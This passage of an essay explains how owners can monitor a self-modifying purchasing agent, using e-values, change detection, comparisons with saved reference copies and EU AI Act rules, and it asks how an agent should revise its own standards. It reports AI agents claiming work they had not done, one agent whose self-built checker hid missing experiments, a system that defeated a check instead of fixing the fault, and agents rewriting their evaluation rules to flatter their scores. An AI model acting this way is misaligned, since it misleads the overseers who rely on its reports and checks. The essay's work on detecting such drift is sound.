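Likewise, the purchasing agent has to make predictions about parcels whose outcomes it can't yet look up. If its files already contain records of last month's deliveries, a timestamp on today's prediction about them proves very little.

### A rule the agent can check after every parcel

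An agent that tests an assumption continuously needs a rule that accounts for repeated checks. Suppose supplier A is punctual exactly 90% of the time, and the agent revises its note as soon as it sees a number of late parcels so high that it would occur less than 5% of the time at that rate. If the agent tested once, after a fixed number of parcels, the chance of a false alarm would be at most 5%. If it tests after every parcel, the chance is 9% within the first 20 parcels and approaches certainty as testing continues indefinitely.

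A different calculation avoids this. The agent compares the assumption that supplier A is punctual at least 90% of the time with the alternative that it is punctual half the time. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 5 for each late parcel, because a late parcel is five times as likely under the alternative (0.5 / 0.1). For each punctual parcel, it multiplies the score by 0.56 (0.5 / 0.9). If the score reaches 20, the agent revises the note.

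| Parcel | Multiply by | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Late | 5 | 5 |
| Punctual | 0.56 | 2.8 |
| Late | 5 | 13.9 |
| Late | 5 | 69 |

The fourth parcel takes the total past 20, so the agent revises its assumption. Statisticians call such a total an e-value, which by definition averages at most 1 if the assumption being tested is true.

The threshold of 20 is easiest to understand if we think of the total as money. The agent starts with $1 and repeatedly bets all of it against the supplier. If supplier A is punctual exactly 90% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.56 ≈ 1, so the bets are fair. If it is punctual 95% of the time, the average is 0.78, and the agent tends to lose. If the agent stops betting once it has $20, fair or unfavorable bets can't raise its average wealth above the initial $1. Reaching $20 with probability *p* would contribute 20*p* to that average, so *p*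 can't exceed 1/20. This result, known as Ville's inequality, holds however many parcels arrive and however often the agent checks.

The total is also the factor by which a Bayesian with the same two hypotheses would multiply the odds that the supplier is unreliable. An agent that began with a credence of 0.80 in the supplier's reliability would now be at 0.05. Mayo criticizes Bayesian measures of evidence because they ignore when a researcher decided to stop, even though the risk of error can grow with every look at the data. Here the risk stays below 5% because the agent fixed both hypotheses in advance. If it instead chose whichever alternative best fitted the parcels so far, the total would eventually pass 20 even for a supplier that is punctual exactly 90% of the time.

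The guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that the agent will notice a real problem. If supplier A is punctual only half the time, the agent will notice after about seven parcels on average. But if the rate has slipped to 80%, the total will more often than not shrink toward zero without ever reaching 20. A good past record also delays detection. After forty punctual parcels, it would take 17 late ones in a row to trigger a revision, so methods for detecting change restart the total.

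The calculation also assumes that the chance of lateness is at most 10% for each parcel, whatever happened to the earlier ones. If two parcels are late because the same truck broke down, the total rises from 1 to 25, even though the agent has learned of only one breakdown.

### Agents that already use such tests

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system that tests scientific hypotheses. One language-model agent designs an experiment that could count against the assumption that there is no effect, and another carries it out. Each experiment produces a p-value, the probability of data at least this extreme if there were no effect. POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value, multiplies the e-values, and accepts the hypothesis if the product passes a threshold set in advance.

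In one example, POPPER tested whether the gene ZAP70 regulates an immune-system protein. The first experiment gave a p-value of 1, which reduced the total to 0.5. The second gave a p-value of 0.0088, which raised the total to 2.67. The third produced no result. The fourth gave a p-value of 0.00047, which brought the total to 30.78, above the threshold of 20 required for a 5% error limit. Huang and colleagues report that POPPER matched nine expert biostatisticians and computational biologists on such tasks in about a tenth of the time.

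POPPER's error guarantee requires the agent to commit to each experiment in advance, without having seen the data that the experiment will use. The guarantee also assumes that each experiment really tests a consequence of the main hypothesis, which is the gap that Szollosi and colleagues point to. POPPER uses another language model to check this, and no statistical theorem covers that model's judgment.

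Other systems apply the idea to an agent's changes to itself. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) studies agents that rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scores higher on a small set of test problems. Over hundreds of attempts on the same problems, some useless edits will score higher by luck. PACE runs the old and new instructions on the same problems and counts only the problems that exactly one version solves. It keeps a running total that starts at 1, multiplying it by 1.5 when the new version wins and by 0.5 when it loses. It accepts the edit if the total reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins.

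When no real improvement was available, agents that kept every higher-scoring version adopted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of these didn't help. Agents using PACE adopted almost none. When the researcher hid one large improvement among the proposals, agents using PACE adopted it and nothing else. With a smaller improvement, they gained 14 percentage points, while agents that kept every higher-scoring version gained 18. The agents ran on small models, with five runs per setting, so the size of the benefit for a current agent is uncertain. But whatever the size of the model, useless edits will sometimes score higher by chance if the scores are noisy.

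### Safe predictions and missing entries

Safe predictions can inflate a tally of successes, but they don't affect an e-value, because a result that is equally likely under both hypotheses multiplies the total by 1. For example, "The parcel will arrive within a month" counts neither for nor against the note. This works only if the agent honestly states how likely the result would be if its assumption were false, so the owner should check that figure first.

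Selective logging is harder to deal with. Thomas and colleagues consider a researcher who privately registers many analyses and later reveals only the successful one. To counter this, registries for human research block near-duplicate entries or make every registration public after a set time. For the shop, the simplest defence is for the ordering software to reject any order without a prediction. The agent could still influence the results by giving supplier A only easy orders, such as small parcels to nearby addresses, so that the log would show only how well A handles easy orders.

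Testing many assumptions raises the risk of mistakes, even for an honest agent. The 5% limit in PACE applies to each edit, so 100 useless edits could lead to as many as five mistakes on average. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a system that instead divides one error budget among all edits, giving each a shrinking share. For example, the purchasing agent could allow 2.5% for the first assumption it tests, 1.25% for the next, and half as much each time after that. The thresholds would then be 40, 80, 160 and so on, and the chance of any false alarm would never exceed 5%. However, the tenth assumption would need a total of 20,480, so the agent would hardly ever revise it. The paper's system leaves the agent unchanged in doubtful cases, which is sensible for optional improvements but can be the worse mistake when a note may already be wrong.

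### When changing the plan is itself learning

Rubin reports that about three-quarters of preregistered studies across five fields departed from their plans in at least one way. In *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration*, Lakens (2024) accepts that a departure can make a test more or less severe, and lists good reasons for one: unforeseen events, mistakes or gaps in the plan, and learning that an assumption behind the test is false. Rubin objects that if researchers may change a plan whenever they have a good reason, nobody can calculate how often the whole procedure would go wrong. In Rubin's view, fixed plans suit settings such as industrial quality control, where people already know what matters and what mistakes cost.

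Routine deliveries are more like quality control than science, so a fixed plan should work well for the shop most of the time. The betting argument also allows more flexibility than Rubin's objection suggests. The game stays fair if a gambler skips a round or changes the next bet, as long as the gambler decides before the outcome. So if the agent hears on Monday that the carrier's drivers will strike, it can log that this week's parcels won't count, and the 5% limit still holds.

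The difficult cases are those where the agent learns of the problem afterwards. Of the four parcels in the table, the second was punctual and the others were late. Suppose the agent then discovers that the second and third traveled during a strike. If it excludes both, two late parcels remain, the total is 25, and it should still revise its note. If it excludes only the late one, the total is 13.9 and it should keep the note. The strike is real, but it is as much a reason to exclude the punctual parcel as the late one.

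A late change of plan is learning if the agent has evidence for it apart from the result it would like to change, and applies it to favorable and unfavorable results alike. The carrier's strike announcement and the wrong street number on a label both meet the first condition, but a guess that the weather was bad doesn't. Even a justified change weakens the statistical guarantee if the agent makes it after the results are in, so the agent should log the new rule and test it on future parcels.

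The agent should also keep the original result. *Best Laid Plans*, a guide for psychologists, notes that most departures from preregistered plans go unreported or are reported in no consistent format. An agent can easily do better by recording "69 under the original plan, 25 without the strike", so the owner can see that the decision about supplier A is the same either way.

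## How can a changed world be told from a changed agent?

Suppose the purchasing agent made the right call on 90% of its orders in January and 70% in June. The success rate alone doesn't show which of three explanations is correct. Supplier A may have become erratic, so that even an agent with January's notes would have done worse in June. The agent's notes may have drifted while the supplier stayed the same. Or neither may have changed, and June was an unlucky month.

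### Scoring a run of forecasts

If the agent states probabilities, a monitor can grade them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = average of (p − x)²,

where p is the forecast probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Forecasters can achieve this in practice. *Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014) reproduces the record of a Chicago weather forecaster whose 2,820 forecasts between 1972 and 1976 were well calibrated.

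The two measures are related. If the agent gives every parcel the same probability f of arriving on time, and a share q of them do, its Brier score is

q(1 − q) + (f − q)².

The first term reflects how unpredictable the parcels are, and the second how badly calibrated the agent is. The table applies the formula to four situations.

| Situation | Forecast | Share on time | Unpredictability | Miscalibration | Brier score |
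|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Supplier gets worse, agent learns | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Supplier gets worse, agent doesn't notice | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Supplier stays the same, agent drifts | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

The agent that learned scores worse than the one that drifted because its supplier has become harder to predict. Calibration is the better measure here, but it can't show whether the supplier or the agent changed, since miscalibration is 0.09 in both cases. With a single supplier, the monitor can find out from the delivery log what share of parcels arrived on time. If the agent faces a different task every day, there is no such rate to check.

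Calibration is also a weak test. *On Individual Risk* (2014) calls it a minimal "sanity check" and notes that a forecaster with a crystal ball, who always answers 0% or 100% and is always right, passes it. An agent that gives every parcel 90% without knowing which ones will be late also passes. A forecaster can even pass without knowing anything about the subject. According to *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008), Foster and Vohra showed that a rule that partly randomizes its forecasts will almost certainly be calibrated in the long run.

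The statistician Philip Dawid proposed judging forecasters by their sequence of predictions, each made before the next outcome is known. Dawid called this approach "prequential", a blend of "predictive" and "sequential" (*Prequential Analysis*). Dawid and Vovk, in *Prequential probability*, state its main principle, that a forecaster should be judged only on the forecasts issued and the outcomes that followed. They also describe a stricter form of calibration, which must hold within subsets picked without knowledge of the outcomes, such as parcels ordered after 3 pm. An agent that gives every parcel a 90% chance of arriving on time would fail this test if parcels ordered after 3 pm were late more often than the rest.

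This suits language models, since monitoring doesn't require understanding how the agent arrived at its forecasts. But the monitor must give the same verdict on two agents that issued the same forecasts for the same parcels, even if only one had rewritten its notes. To tell whether the world or the agent changed, the monitor needs to compare the forecasts with those a different version of the agent would have made, which the principle excludes.

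### Detecting a change

A monitor first has to detect that something has changed. A classical method is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial inspection. Suppose supplier A normally delivers 10% of its parcels late, and the owner wants to know quickly if that rises to 50%. The monitor keeps a score that starts at zero, adding 3 for each late parcel and subtracting 1 for each on-time one, but never letting the score fall below zero. It raises an alarm when the score reaches 10.

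| Parcel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | on time | late | on time | late | late | on time | late |
| Total | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 10 |

With these settings, a supplier that is late 10% of the time causes a false alarm about once every 950 parcels. If the supplier starts being late half the time, the alarm comes after about ten parcels. The floor at zero stops a good record from delaying the alarm. After forty punctual parcels, four late ones in a row trigger it, whereas the betting total that an agent can use to test a prediction would require 17 in a row.

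The owner had to choose the rates of 10% and 50% in advance. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) objects that standard methods such as CUSUM make very strong assumptions about the data before and after the change, which people usually can't specify. A conformal test martingale avoids this by comparing each parcel with those that came before it:

1. The monitor gives each parcel a strangeness score, such as the number of hours it took.
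2. It finds the share of parcels so far, including the new one, that are at least as strange, and breaks ties at random. This share is the conformal p-value. If nothing has changed, the new parcel is equally likely to rank anywhere, so the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1.
3. It keeps a running total that starts at 1 and multiplies it by 0.5/√p after each parcel. This factor averages 1 when the p-values spread evenly.
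4. It raises the alarm if the total reaches 20, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%.

The slowest of 25 parcels has a p-value of at most 0.04, so it multiplies the total by at least 2.5. A parcel in the middle of the ranking multiplies it by about 0.7. If the total is 1 after 24 parcels and each of the next four is slower than every earlier one, the total passes 40.

*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) shows that this kind of detector can take a long time to detect a change. One reason is that each slow parcel joins the comparison group, so slow parcels gradually stop looking strange.

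Neither method shows whether a change was justified. If the monitor tracks the agent's errors, a supplier's new warehouse and a garbled note can set off the same alarm. If it tracks how often the agent orders from supplier B, the alarm will sound whether the agent switches for good reasons or bad ones.

### Running the old agent again

Unlike a human buyer, an agent can return to its state last January if the shop owner saved its notes, instructions, tools and model version at the time. The owner can then run this reference copy and the current agent on both the January cases and the June cases. The table shows two invented outcomes.

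| Version | Old cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reference copy | 90% | 70% |
| Current agent, first outcome | 88% | 86% |
| Current agent, second outcome | 75% | 68% |

The reference copy hasn't changed, so its fall from 90% to 70% must come from a change in the cases. In the first outcome, the current agent has learned, because it does 16 points better than the reference copy on new cases and has lost only two points on old ones. In the second, it has lost 15 points on old cases and gained nothing on new ones, so it has drifted.

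In the first outcome, an owner without the reference copy would see success fall from 90% to 86% and might suspect slight drift, although the agent had made up most of a 20-point loss. In the second, the owner would see a fall to 68% and might blame the agent for all of it, although the reference copy would have scored only 70%.

The old cases are just as important, because on new cases alone the drifted agent looks about as good as its reference copy. Das and colleagues compared self-updating agents with unchanged copies on new tasks, which reveals harm on those tasks but can't show what the agents have forgotten.

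The comparison is fair only if neither copy has the answers in its notes. The new cases should therefore date from after the agent's latest edit, and the old cases from after the owner saved the reference copy but before anything changed. Both copies also need to run on the same model. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, the owner can run both sets of notes on the new one, which still isolates the effect of the notes.

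Forecasts are easier to compare than decisions. If the reference copy would have chosen supplier B for an order that went to supplier A, the log doesn't show when B's parcel would have arrived. But both copies can forecast when A's parcel will arrive.

The percentages measure how well the agent's changes worked, which is only indirect evidence that they were justified. If every new case concerns supplier A, a single lucky edit could account for all 16 points. Luck is a much less likely explanation for an improvement across cases that depend on many different assumptions.

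### Old cases with outdated answers

Suppose supplier A moved its warehouse in March, and parcels that used to take three days now take five. An agent that has learned this will answer "five days" on a January case and be marked wrong. If many old cases depend on the old warehouse, its score could fall well below the 75% in the second outcome.

The owner can reduce this problem by including the date in each case. An agent whose notes read "three days until March, five since" can then answer both correctly. An agent that stores only the latest value will fail the old case, but that matters little to the shop, since it will never place another order in January.

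The owner could also set aside the old cases whose answers no longer hold and count losses only on the rest. Someone other than the agent should decide which cases to set aside, because an agent that wrongly believes supplier A has moved would dismiss every case that contradicts that belief as out of date.

### Differences that come from chance

Because a language model's output is partly random, two runs of an unchanged agent rarely get the same score. If an agent has an 89% chance of getting each case right, its scores on two runs of 100 cases will differ by two points or more most of the time. The two-point loss on old cases in the first outcome therefore means very little. Gaps of 15 or 16 points would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The owner would need about 2,000 cases to bring the typical chance difference down to one point. Running the reference copy twice on the same cases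 is a simple way to measure chance differences.

Small losses can still add up. If the owner compares each version only with the one before it, ten updates that each lose one point could all go unnoticed, though the total loss is ten points. The owner should therefore keep an early reference copy as well as a recent one.

Chance also makes useless edits look helpful if the owner tests them only on recent failures. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of success on each of 100 cases, so it fails about 30. If it tries all 100 again with the same notes, it will get about 21 of those 30 right. It will also fail about 21 of the 70 it got right before, but the owner won't see this without retesting those cases too.

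### When do agents that modify themselves reliably improve?

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, address this problem for agents that rewrite their prompts, code and tools while the model stays fixed. Their condition for a reliable improvement is that gains on tasks the agent used to fail must outweigh possible losses on tasks it used to solve:

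L > (1 − Z) · δ.

Here Z is the agent's current failure rate, L is how much the formerly failed tasks add to its overall success rate, and δ is the largest average change the test allows on formerly solved tasks. Because results vary between runs, a task the agent solves 70% of the time counts partly as solved and partly as failed.

Suppose the purchasing agent fails 20% of its tasks, and the owner allows an average change of 5 points on the rest. The formerly failed tasks must then add more than 0.8 × 5 = 4 points to the overall success rate. They are a fifth of all tasks, so the agent's success rate on them must rise by more than 20 points.

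The validation rule that Cai and colleagues built on this condition also allows for measurement error. In an experiment with data-science programming problems, they used a similar statistical test to judge 288 proposed modifications and accepted only two. They then ran the agents three more times on problems held back from the original test and estimated that 26% to 39% of the proposals met the target, depending on how the agent had generated them.

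The test may still have been right to reject some of that third of the proposals. The target required formerly failed problems to add at least 5 points to the overall success rate, but it allowed an average change of up to 50 points on formerly solved ones, so a proposal could meet it and still do harm overall. The estimates were also very uncertain. Stronger evidence that the test wrongly rejected a proposal comes from one that the researchers examined more closely, which raised overall success on the held-back problems by at least 5.6 points. The original test had estimated its gain on formerly failed problems at 14.6 points, but with only 48 problems, it couldn't rule out a gain as low as 3.8.

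A strict test therefore protects against drift but risks entrenchment, especially when there are few cases. The problem grows as an agent improves, because the remaining gains are smaller and harder to detect. Cai and colleagues prove a lower limit on the number of test runs needed in the worst case, and this limit doubles each time the gap to a perfect score halves.

Their guarantees also assume that somebody can score every task and that the mix of tasks stays the same. If the mix changes, the guaranteed improvement shrinks by an amount that depends on the size of the change.

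### Substantial modification in EU law

Similar questions arise under the EU's AI Act. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements, and they need a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change, made after the system is on the market or in service, that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

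Learning after release doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider planned and assessed the changes in advance, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. The legal test therefore concerns whether the provider anticipated a change, not whether the agent's evidence justified it. An agent that learns something true could still need a new assessment if nobody had planned for the change.

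Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents under EU Law* that providers can't apply this definition unless they can replay an agent's memory updates. Otherwise, "drift and variance become indistinguishable", meaning the provider can't tell a real shift from the ordinary variation that the assessment covered. They recommend saving versions of the agent's memory, tools and policies at set intervals as reference copies. The provider would still need repeated runs to measure the variation.

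In an example from CERRE, updating one system changes the world for another. A hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another to watch for complications afterwards. The second uses the first's estimate to set its alarm threshold. An update that makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients could make the second less reliable, even though nobody has changed the second. A crossed comparison would show that the second system's current version and reference copy perform equally badly on new patients, so the cause must lie outside that system.

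According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the high-risk rules start to apply to listed uses such as recruitment on 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices on 2 August 2028. A shop's purchasing agent would probably fall outside these rules, but its owner has the same practical reason to keep old versions.

### Outcomes that come late or never

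All these methods need outcomes, and some outcomes take months to arrive. If the agent assumes in June that a line of toys will sell out by Christmas, it may rewrite its notes twenty times before anyone knows whether it was right. Each forecast should therefore be labeled with the version of the notes it was based on, so that the owner can trace a bad result to the right edit.

Scoring only the outcomes that have arrived can also mislead. Suppose the agent orders ten parcels on Monday, of which eight take two days and two take nine. The parcels that have arrived by Friday took two days on average, but the average for all ten is 3.4. An agent that updates its notes every Friday from completed deliveries would keep underestimating delivery times. The owner can avoid this by scoring predictions with a fixed deadline, such as "this parcel will arrive by Thursday", because a parcel still missing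 at the deadline then counts as late.

Sometimes an assumption changes for the worse before the change affects the agent's results. If a clean-up pass shortens "three days, except in December" to "three days", the agent will do just as well as its reference copy until December. Chen and colleagues warn that harmful information can lie dormant in an agent's memory across sessions, and that scores for final results don't measure such causes. To find these changes sooner, the owner can list the entries that differ between the two copies and write a test case for each. In June, for example, a test order dated December would expose the missing exception.

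Other assumptions may never be tested against an outcome. The agent might have noted that supplier B can deliver within a day if the shop's stockroom floods. If the agent changes this to "within an hour" in a later session, ordinary orders won't show whether the new figure is right. Giving both copies an invented flood would reveal the change, but not which answer is right. The owner could ask supplier B or place an urgent trial order. If neither is possible, the owner can only go back to the session in which the agent made the change and check what evidence it had.

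## What if the agent also revises its standards or its goals?

The purchasing agent's rules for judging evidence are in its notes too, so it can rewrite them. Suppose 12 of supplier A's last 20 parcels arrived within three days, and seven of the eight late ones have gaps in their tracking records. If the agent writes the rule "ignore deliveries with incomplete tracking", supplier A's calculated on-time rate rises from 60% (12 of 20) to 92% (12 of 13).

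If the agent now tests the rule, the rule will pass, because the agent forecasts that 92% of parcels will arrive on time and 92% of the parcels it counts do. A monitor that grades the agent by the agent's current rules will also find the forecasts very well calibrated.

The rule could still be a good one if, for example, the carrier's scanners broke down and logged seven on-time parcels days after they arrived. But if parcels lose their tracking when they are misplaced in a depot, the agent is discarding evidence of delays. The rule does equally well on its own test in both cases.

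Research on agents that set their own standards is growing. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) counts 318 papers on self-evaluation, 82% of them from 2026. Some describe research agents that revise their own rubrics, the lists of criteria they use to grade their work.

### Methods that recommend themselves

Lewis's 1971 paper *Immodest Inductive Methods* discusses the same problem for any systematic way of turning evidence into degrees of belief. Someone can use such a method to estimate how accurate it and its rivals are. Lewis calls a method immodest if, by its own estimate, no rival is more accurate. In an example he takes from the philosopher Stephen Barker, a fortune-teller checks whether her crystal ball is reliable by looking into it, and sees the answer "Yes".

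Many rival methods can pass this test at once. If accuracy is measured by the Brier score, every coherent agent expects its own forecast to do best, because any other forecast looks miscalibrated according to the agent's own credences. The table gives the expected scores under the two rules for counting parcels (lower is better).

| Rule used to estimate accuracy | Expected score of a 60% forecast | Expected score of a 92% forecast |
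|---|---|---|
| Count every parcel | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Ignore incomplete tracking | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Each rule favors its own forecast. The agent would also seem to have improved since it changed the rule, because its expected score fell from 0.24 to 0.07.

Other measures of accuracy are more selective, but passing the test still isn't a good sign. Lewis examined a family of methods from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Applied to parcels, they estimate the chance that the next one will be punctual as

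(punctual parcels + λ/2) / (all parcels + λ).

The agent makes its estimate as if it had already seen λ extra parcels, half of them punctual, so a larger λ makes it more cautious. After one punctual parcel, the estimate is 0.67 if λ is 2 and 1 if λ is 0. Lewis used one of Carnap's measures of accuracy to prove that, for any given evidence, exactly one method in the family is immodest. After a single parcel, or several with the same result, that method is the one with λ = 0, which makes the agent certain that the next parcel will be like the others. Lewis thought this so unreasonable that he preferred to reject the measure.

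Failing the test is more informative than passing it. If an agent trusts a method that rates a rival as more accurate, the agent should switch to the rival. Lewis therefore treats immodesty as necessary for a good method but not sufficient. If the agent's new rule rated the old one as more accurate, the owner could reject the new rule at once.

### A gauge checked against its own readings

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a similar problem in 2000. In his example, Roxanne doesn't know whether her car's fuel gauge is reliable. She sees that it reads "full", believes that the tank is full, and concludes that the gauge was right this time. After many days of this, she infers from the gauge's perfect record that it is reliable. Her reasoning is known as bootstrapping, and most philosophers agree that it can't justify her conclusion.

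The purchasing agent does the same if it copies delivery dates from the carrier's tracking page into its log, then compares the page with the log and finds 50 matches out of 50.

In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum argues that the fault lies in what he calls a "no-lose investigation". Before Roxanne starts, she has no justification for believing that the gauge is reliable, and she knows that nothing she is about to do could give her reason to think it unreliable. Yet if bootstrapping worked, she would also know that if the gauge is reliable, she will end up with a justified belief that it is. Titelbaum compares her to a king who wants to know whether his jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests, and to invent convincing ones if he has none. The stories can't settle the question, even if they happen to be true. Similarly, an agent can't test its new rule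 by searching its log only for cases that favor it.

Philosophers disagree about how far the problem extends. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that bootstrapping arises on any theory that lets people rely on a source before they have reason to think it reliable. A stricter theory could require people to know that a source is reliable before they can learn anything else from it, but *The Problem of Easy Knowledge* notes that this raises the old puzzle of how anyone could begin to know anything. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, defends a version of the strict view, on which Roxanne's mistake is to trust the gauge about the fuel in the first place. On Barnett's view, every date in the shop's log would be in doubt until the agent has some reason to trust the tracking page. More permissive views would let the agent use the dates, but on either view the 50 matches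 give it no further reason to trust the page.

Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, argue that philosophers shouldn't reject all reasoning of this type, because fairly modest restrictions can block the bad cases. One practical restriction, which Titelbaum's diagnosis suggests, is that before running a check, the agent should be able to name a result that would count against what it is checking.

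Current research agents often run checks that are too easy to pass. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) reports a test in which nine agents were each asked to write papers on 15 open research problems from scientists. When an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it to review its work, for up to five rounds or until it judged the submission complete. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed an integrity check, and in 68 the agent claimed work it hadn't done. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, while six agents never passed.

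The researchers also read the records of 64 runs and found lenient self-verification in 58. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four off the list it used to launch them. It then built a completion checker from the same list, so the checker could not detect that those four were missing. The checker reported "41/41", and Claude kept relying on it in later reviews.

The 58 cases cover a broad category that includes accepting results despite contrary evidence and treating a limited check as proof that the whole task is complete. They show that agents often apply weak standards to their own work, but not that the standards weaken over time. The integrity figures also rely on GPT-6 Astra as the judge, which was also the agent that did best. People audited the 64 runs, so that audit doesn't have this problem.

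Agents can also weaken a check. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) reports that a self-improving system scored highly by defeating a check instead of fixing the fault it was meant to detect.

### Rebuilding the ship at sea

An agent need not keep its original standards forever, but it can't replace them all at once, because it would then have no basis for choosing new ones. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared people who want to improve their knowledge to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea. They can replace any beam, but they need the rest of the ship for support while they do it.

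In *Neurath's Ship Metaphor*, Zovko and Renić (2024) object that shipbuilders can replace planks one by one only in a dock. An agent is better placed than sailors at sea because its owner can stop it, save a copy, and try out a new rule before the agent relies on it.

Moral philosophers revise standards by a method called reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls made famous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that a person compares general principles with judgments about particular cases and adjusts whichever seems less credible, until the two agree. Any principle or judgment can be revised. In the demanding version that Rawls favored, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for them, and relevant theories from other fields.

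Agreement reached this way could be circular. To prevent this, the philosopher Norman Daniels proposed an independence constraint, under which a background theory adds support to a principle only if it doesn't rest on the same judgments as the principle. The purchasing agent would violate this constraint if it distrusted the seven tracking records because it believed supplier A was reliable, then cited the remaining records as proof of supplier A's reliability. It would satisfy the constraint if it found that other suppliers' parcels had the same gaps that week and that the shop had signed for those parcels on time.

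Scientific standards have sometimes improved without a secure starting point. Early thermometers gave different readings depending on the liquid inside. According to NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on a book by the philosopher Hasok Chang, thermometers that agreed at 0°C and 100°C could, in the same bath, read 50°C with mercury, 44°C with alcohol and 26°C with water. To choose between them, scientists needed to know which liquid expands evenly as it warms, but as Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* points out, testing that seemed to require a thermometer they already trusted.

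In the 1840s the physicist Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without already having one he could trust. If a type of thermometer is sound, two instruments of that type should agree with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass failed this test because they disagreed at high temperatures. Air thermometers filled to different pressures could have failed too, but they agreed closely. This didn't prove that they were right, since they could all have been wrong in the same way. Chang calls the wider process "epistemic iteration", which The HPS Podcast describes as starting from an imperfect position and using the results of inquiry to correct it.

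Medicine learned a better standard too. A doctor who judges a drug by whether patients improve afterwards can give other patients an inert pill and find that many of them also improve. By the doctor's own standard the inert pill works, and that absurd result is a good reason to compare treated patients with a control group. But a standard adopted as a correction can also lead people to overlook whatever it doesn't measure. According to *Placebo controls and epistemic control in orthodox medicine*, medical science first gained trust in its methods because they produced results, but doctors now accept results because the right method produced them. The article argues that this has narrowed medicine's view of what the relationship between doctor and patient can do for healing.

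### When should a new standard replace the old one?

Changing one part at a time, as Neurath's image suggests, makes it easier to see what each change did, but it makes more sense to change linked rules together and keep the rest fixed. If the agent starts counting delivery time from the order instead of from dispatch, for example, it must also adjust its three-day target.

Small steps can also lead far in the wrong direction. Suppose the agent requires ten deliveries before it revises a supplier's entry. It replays last year's orders with a minimum of nine, sees that almost nothing changes, and adopts the new minimum. After nine such steps, it needs only one delivery to revise the entry.

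*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves a related result about agents that replace themselves repeatedly and score each version under a time limit. Every replacement can raise the measured score while the true score falls. Suppose the purchasing agent judges each change by how many problems with suppliers it resolves within a week. A change looks like an improvement if it resolves two more problems within the week, even if it leaves unresolved three that used to take a month. After ten such changes, the measured total is up by 20 and the true total is down by 10. The proof does not assume that the agent deceives anyone. A later evaluation with a long enough time limit would expose the loss.

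The old standard should also justify the new one. *Goedel Machines* describes the strictest version of this condition, a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs. It makes a change only after proving, from its existing assumptions, that the change serves its existing goal. Real agents can rarely prove this for messy tasks, but the idea also works with weaker evidence. The agent could adopt its tracking rule only if its previous rule, applied to all the records, supports the change.

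Judging a new standard by the old one blocks some convenient revisions, but it also passes on any fault in the old one. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models agents that generate variants of themselves and keep the best. If the target they evaluate against is wrong, generating more variants brings them to the wrong behavior faster, while their measured performance improves. In the model, real outcomes can eventually correct the error, but perhaps slowly.

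Taken strictly, the condition would also rule out some real progress, because an agent using a poor standard may be unable to recognize a better one. The history of thermometers suggests a looser version. People first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with touch in clear cases, such as ice and boiling water. Later they trusted thermometers over touch, which gives conflicting answers about the same water when one hand has just been in hot water and the other in cold. A new standard should agree with the old one where the old one worked well, and explain the old one's mistakes elsewhere.

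Both conditions need an external check that neither version of the agent controls. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise says that standards must be testable independently of the rule under revision. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends grading saved versions of an agent with both old and new evaluators. Here are some invented results:

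| Version of the agent | Old standard | New standard |
|---|---|---|
| January | 70% | 84% |
| June | 69% | 85% |

An owner who graded each version by the standard in use at the time would see a rise from 70% to 85%, nearly all of it from the change of standard. The table doesn't show which standard is better. To find out, the owner needs a record of what actually happened, such as the sheet staff sign when parcels reach the stockroom. If the sheet shows that the seven parcels arrived on time, the agent was right to distrust their tracking.

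Some self-improving systems already include a check of this type. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets evaluators evolve along with the agents they judge, but it promotes a new evaluator only after checking it against known correct answers. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), the AIDE² system keeps changes it makes to itself only after a hidden evaluation.

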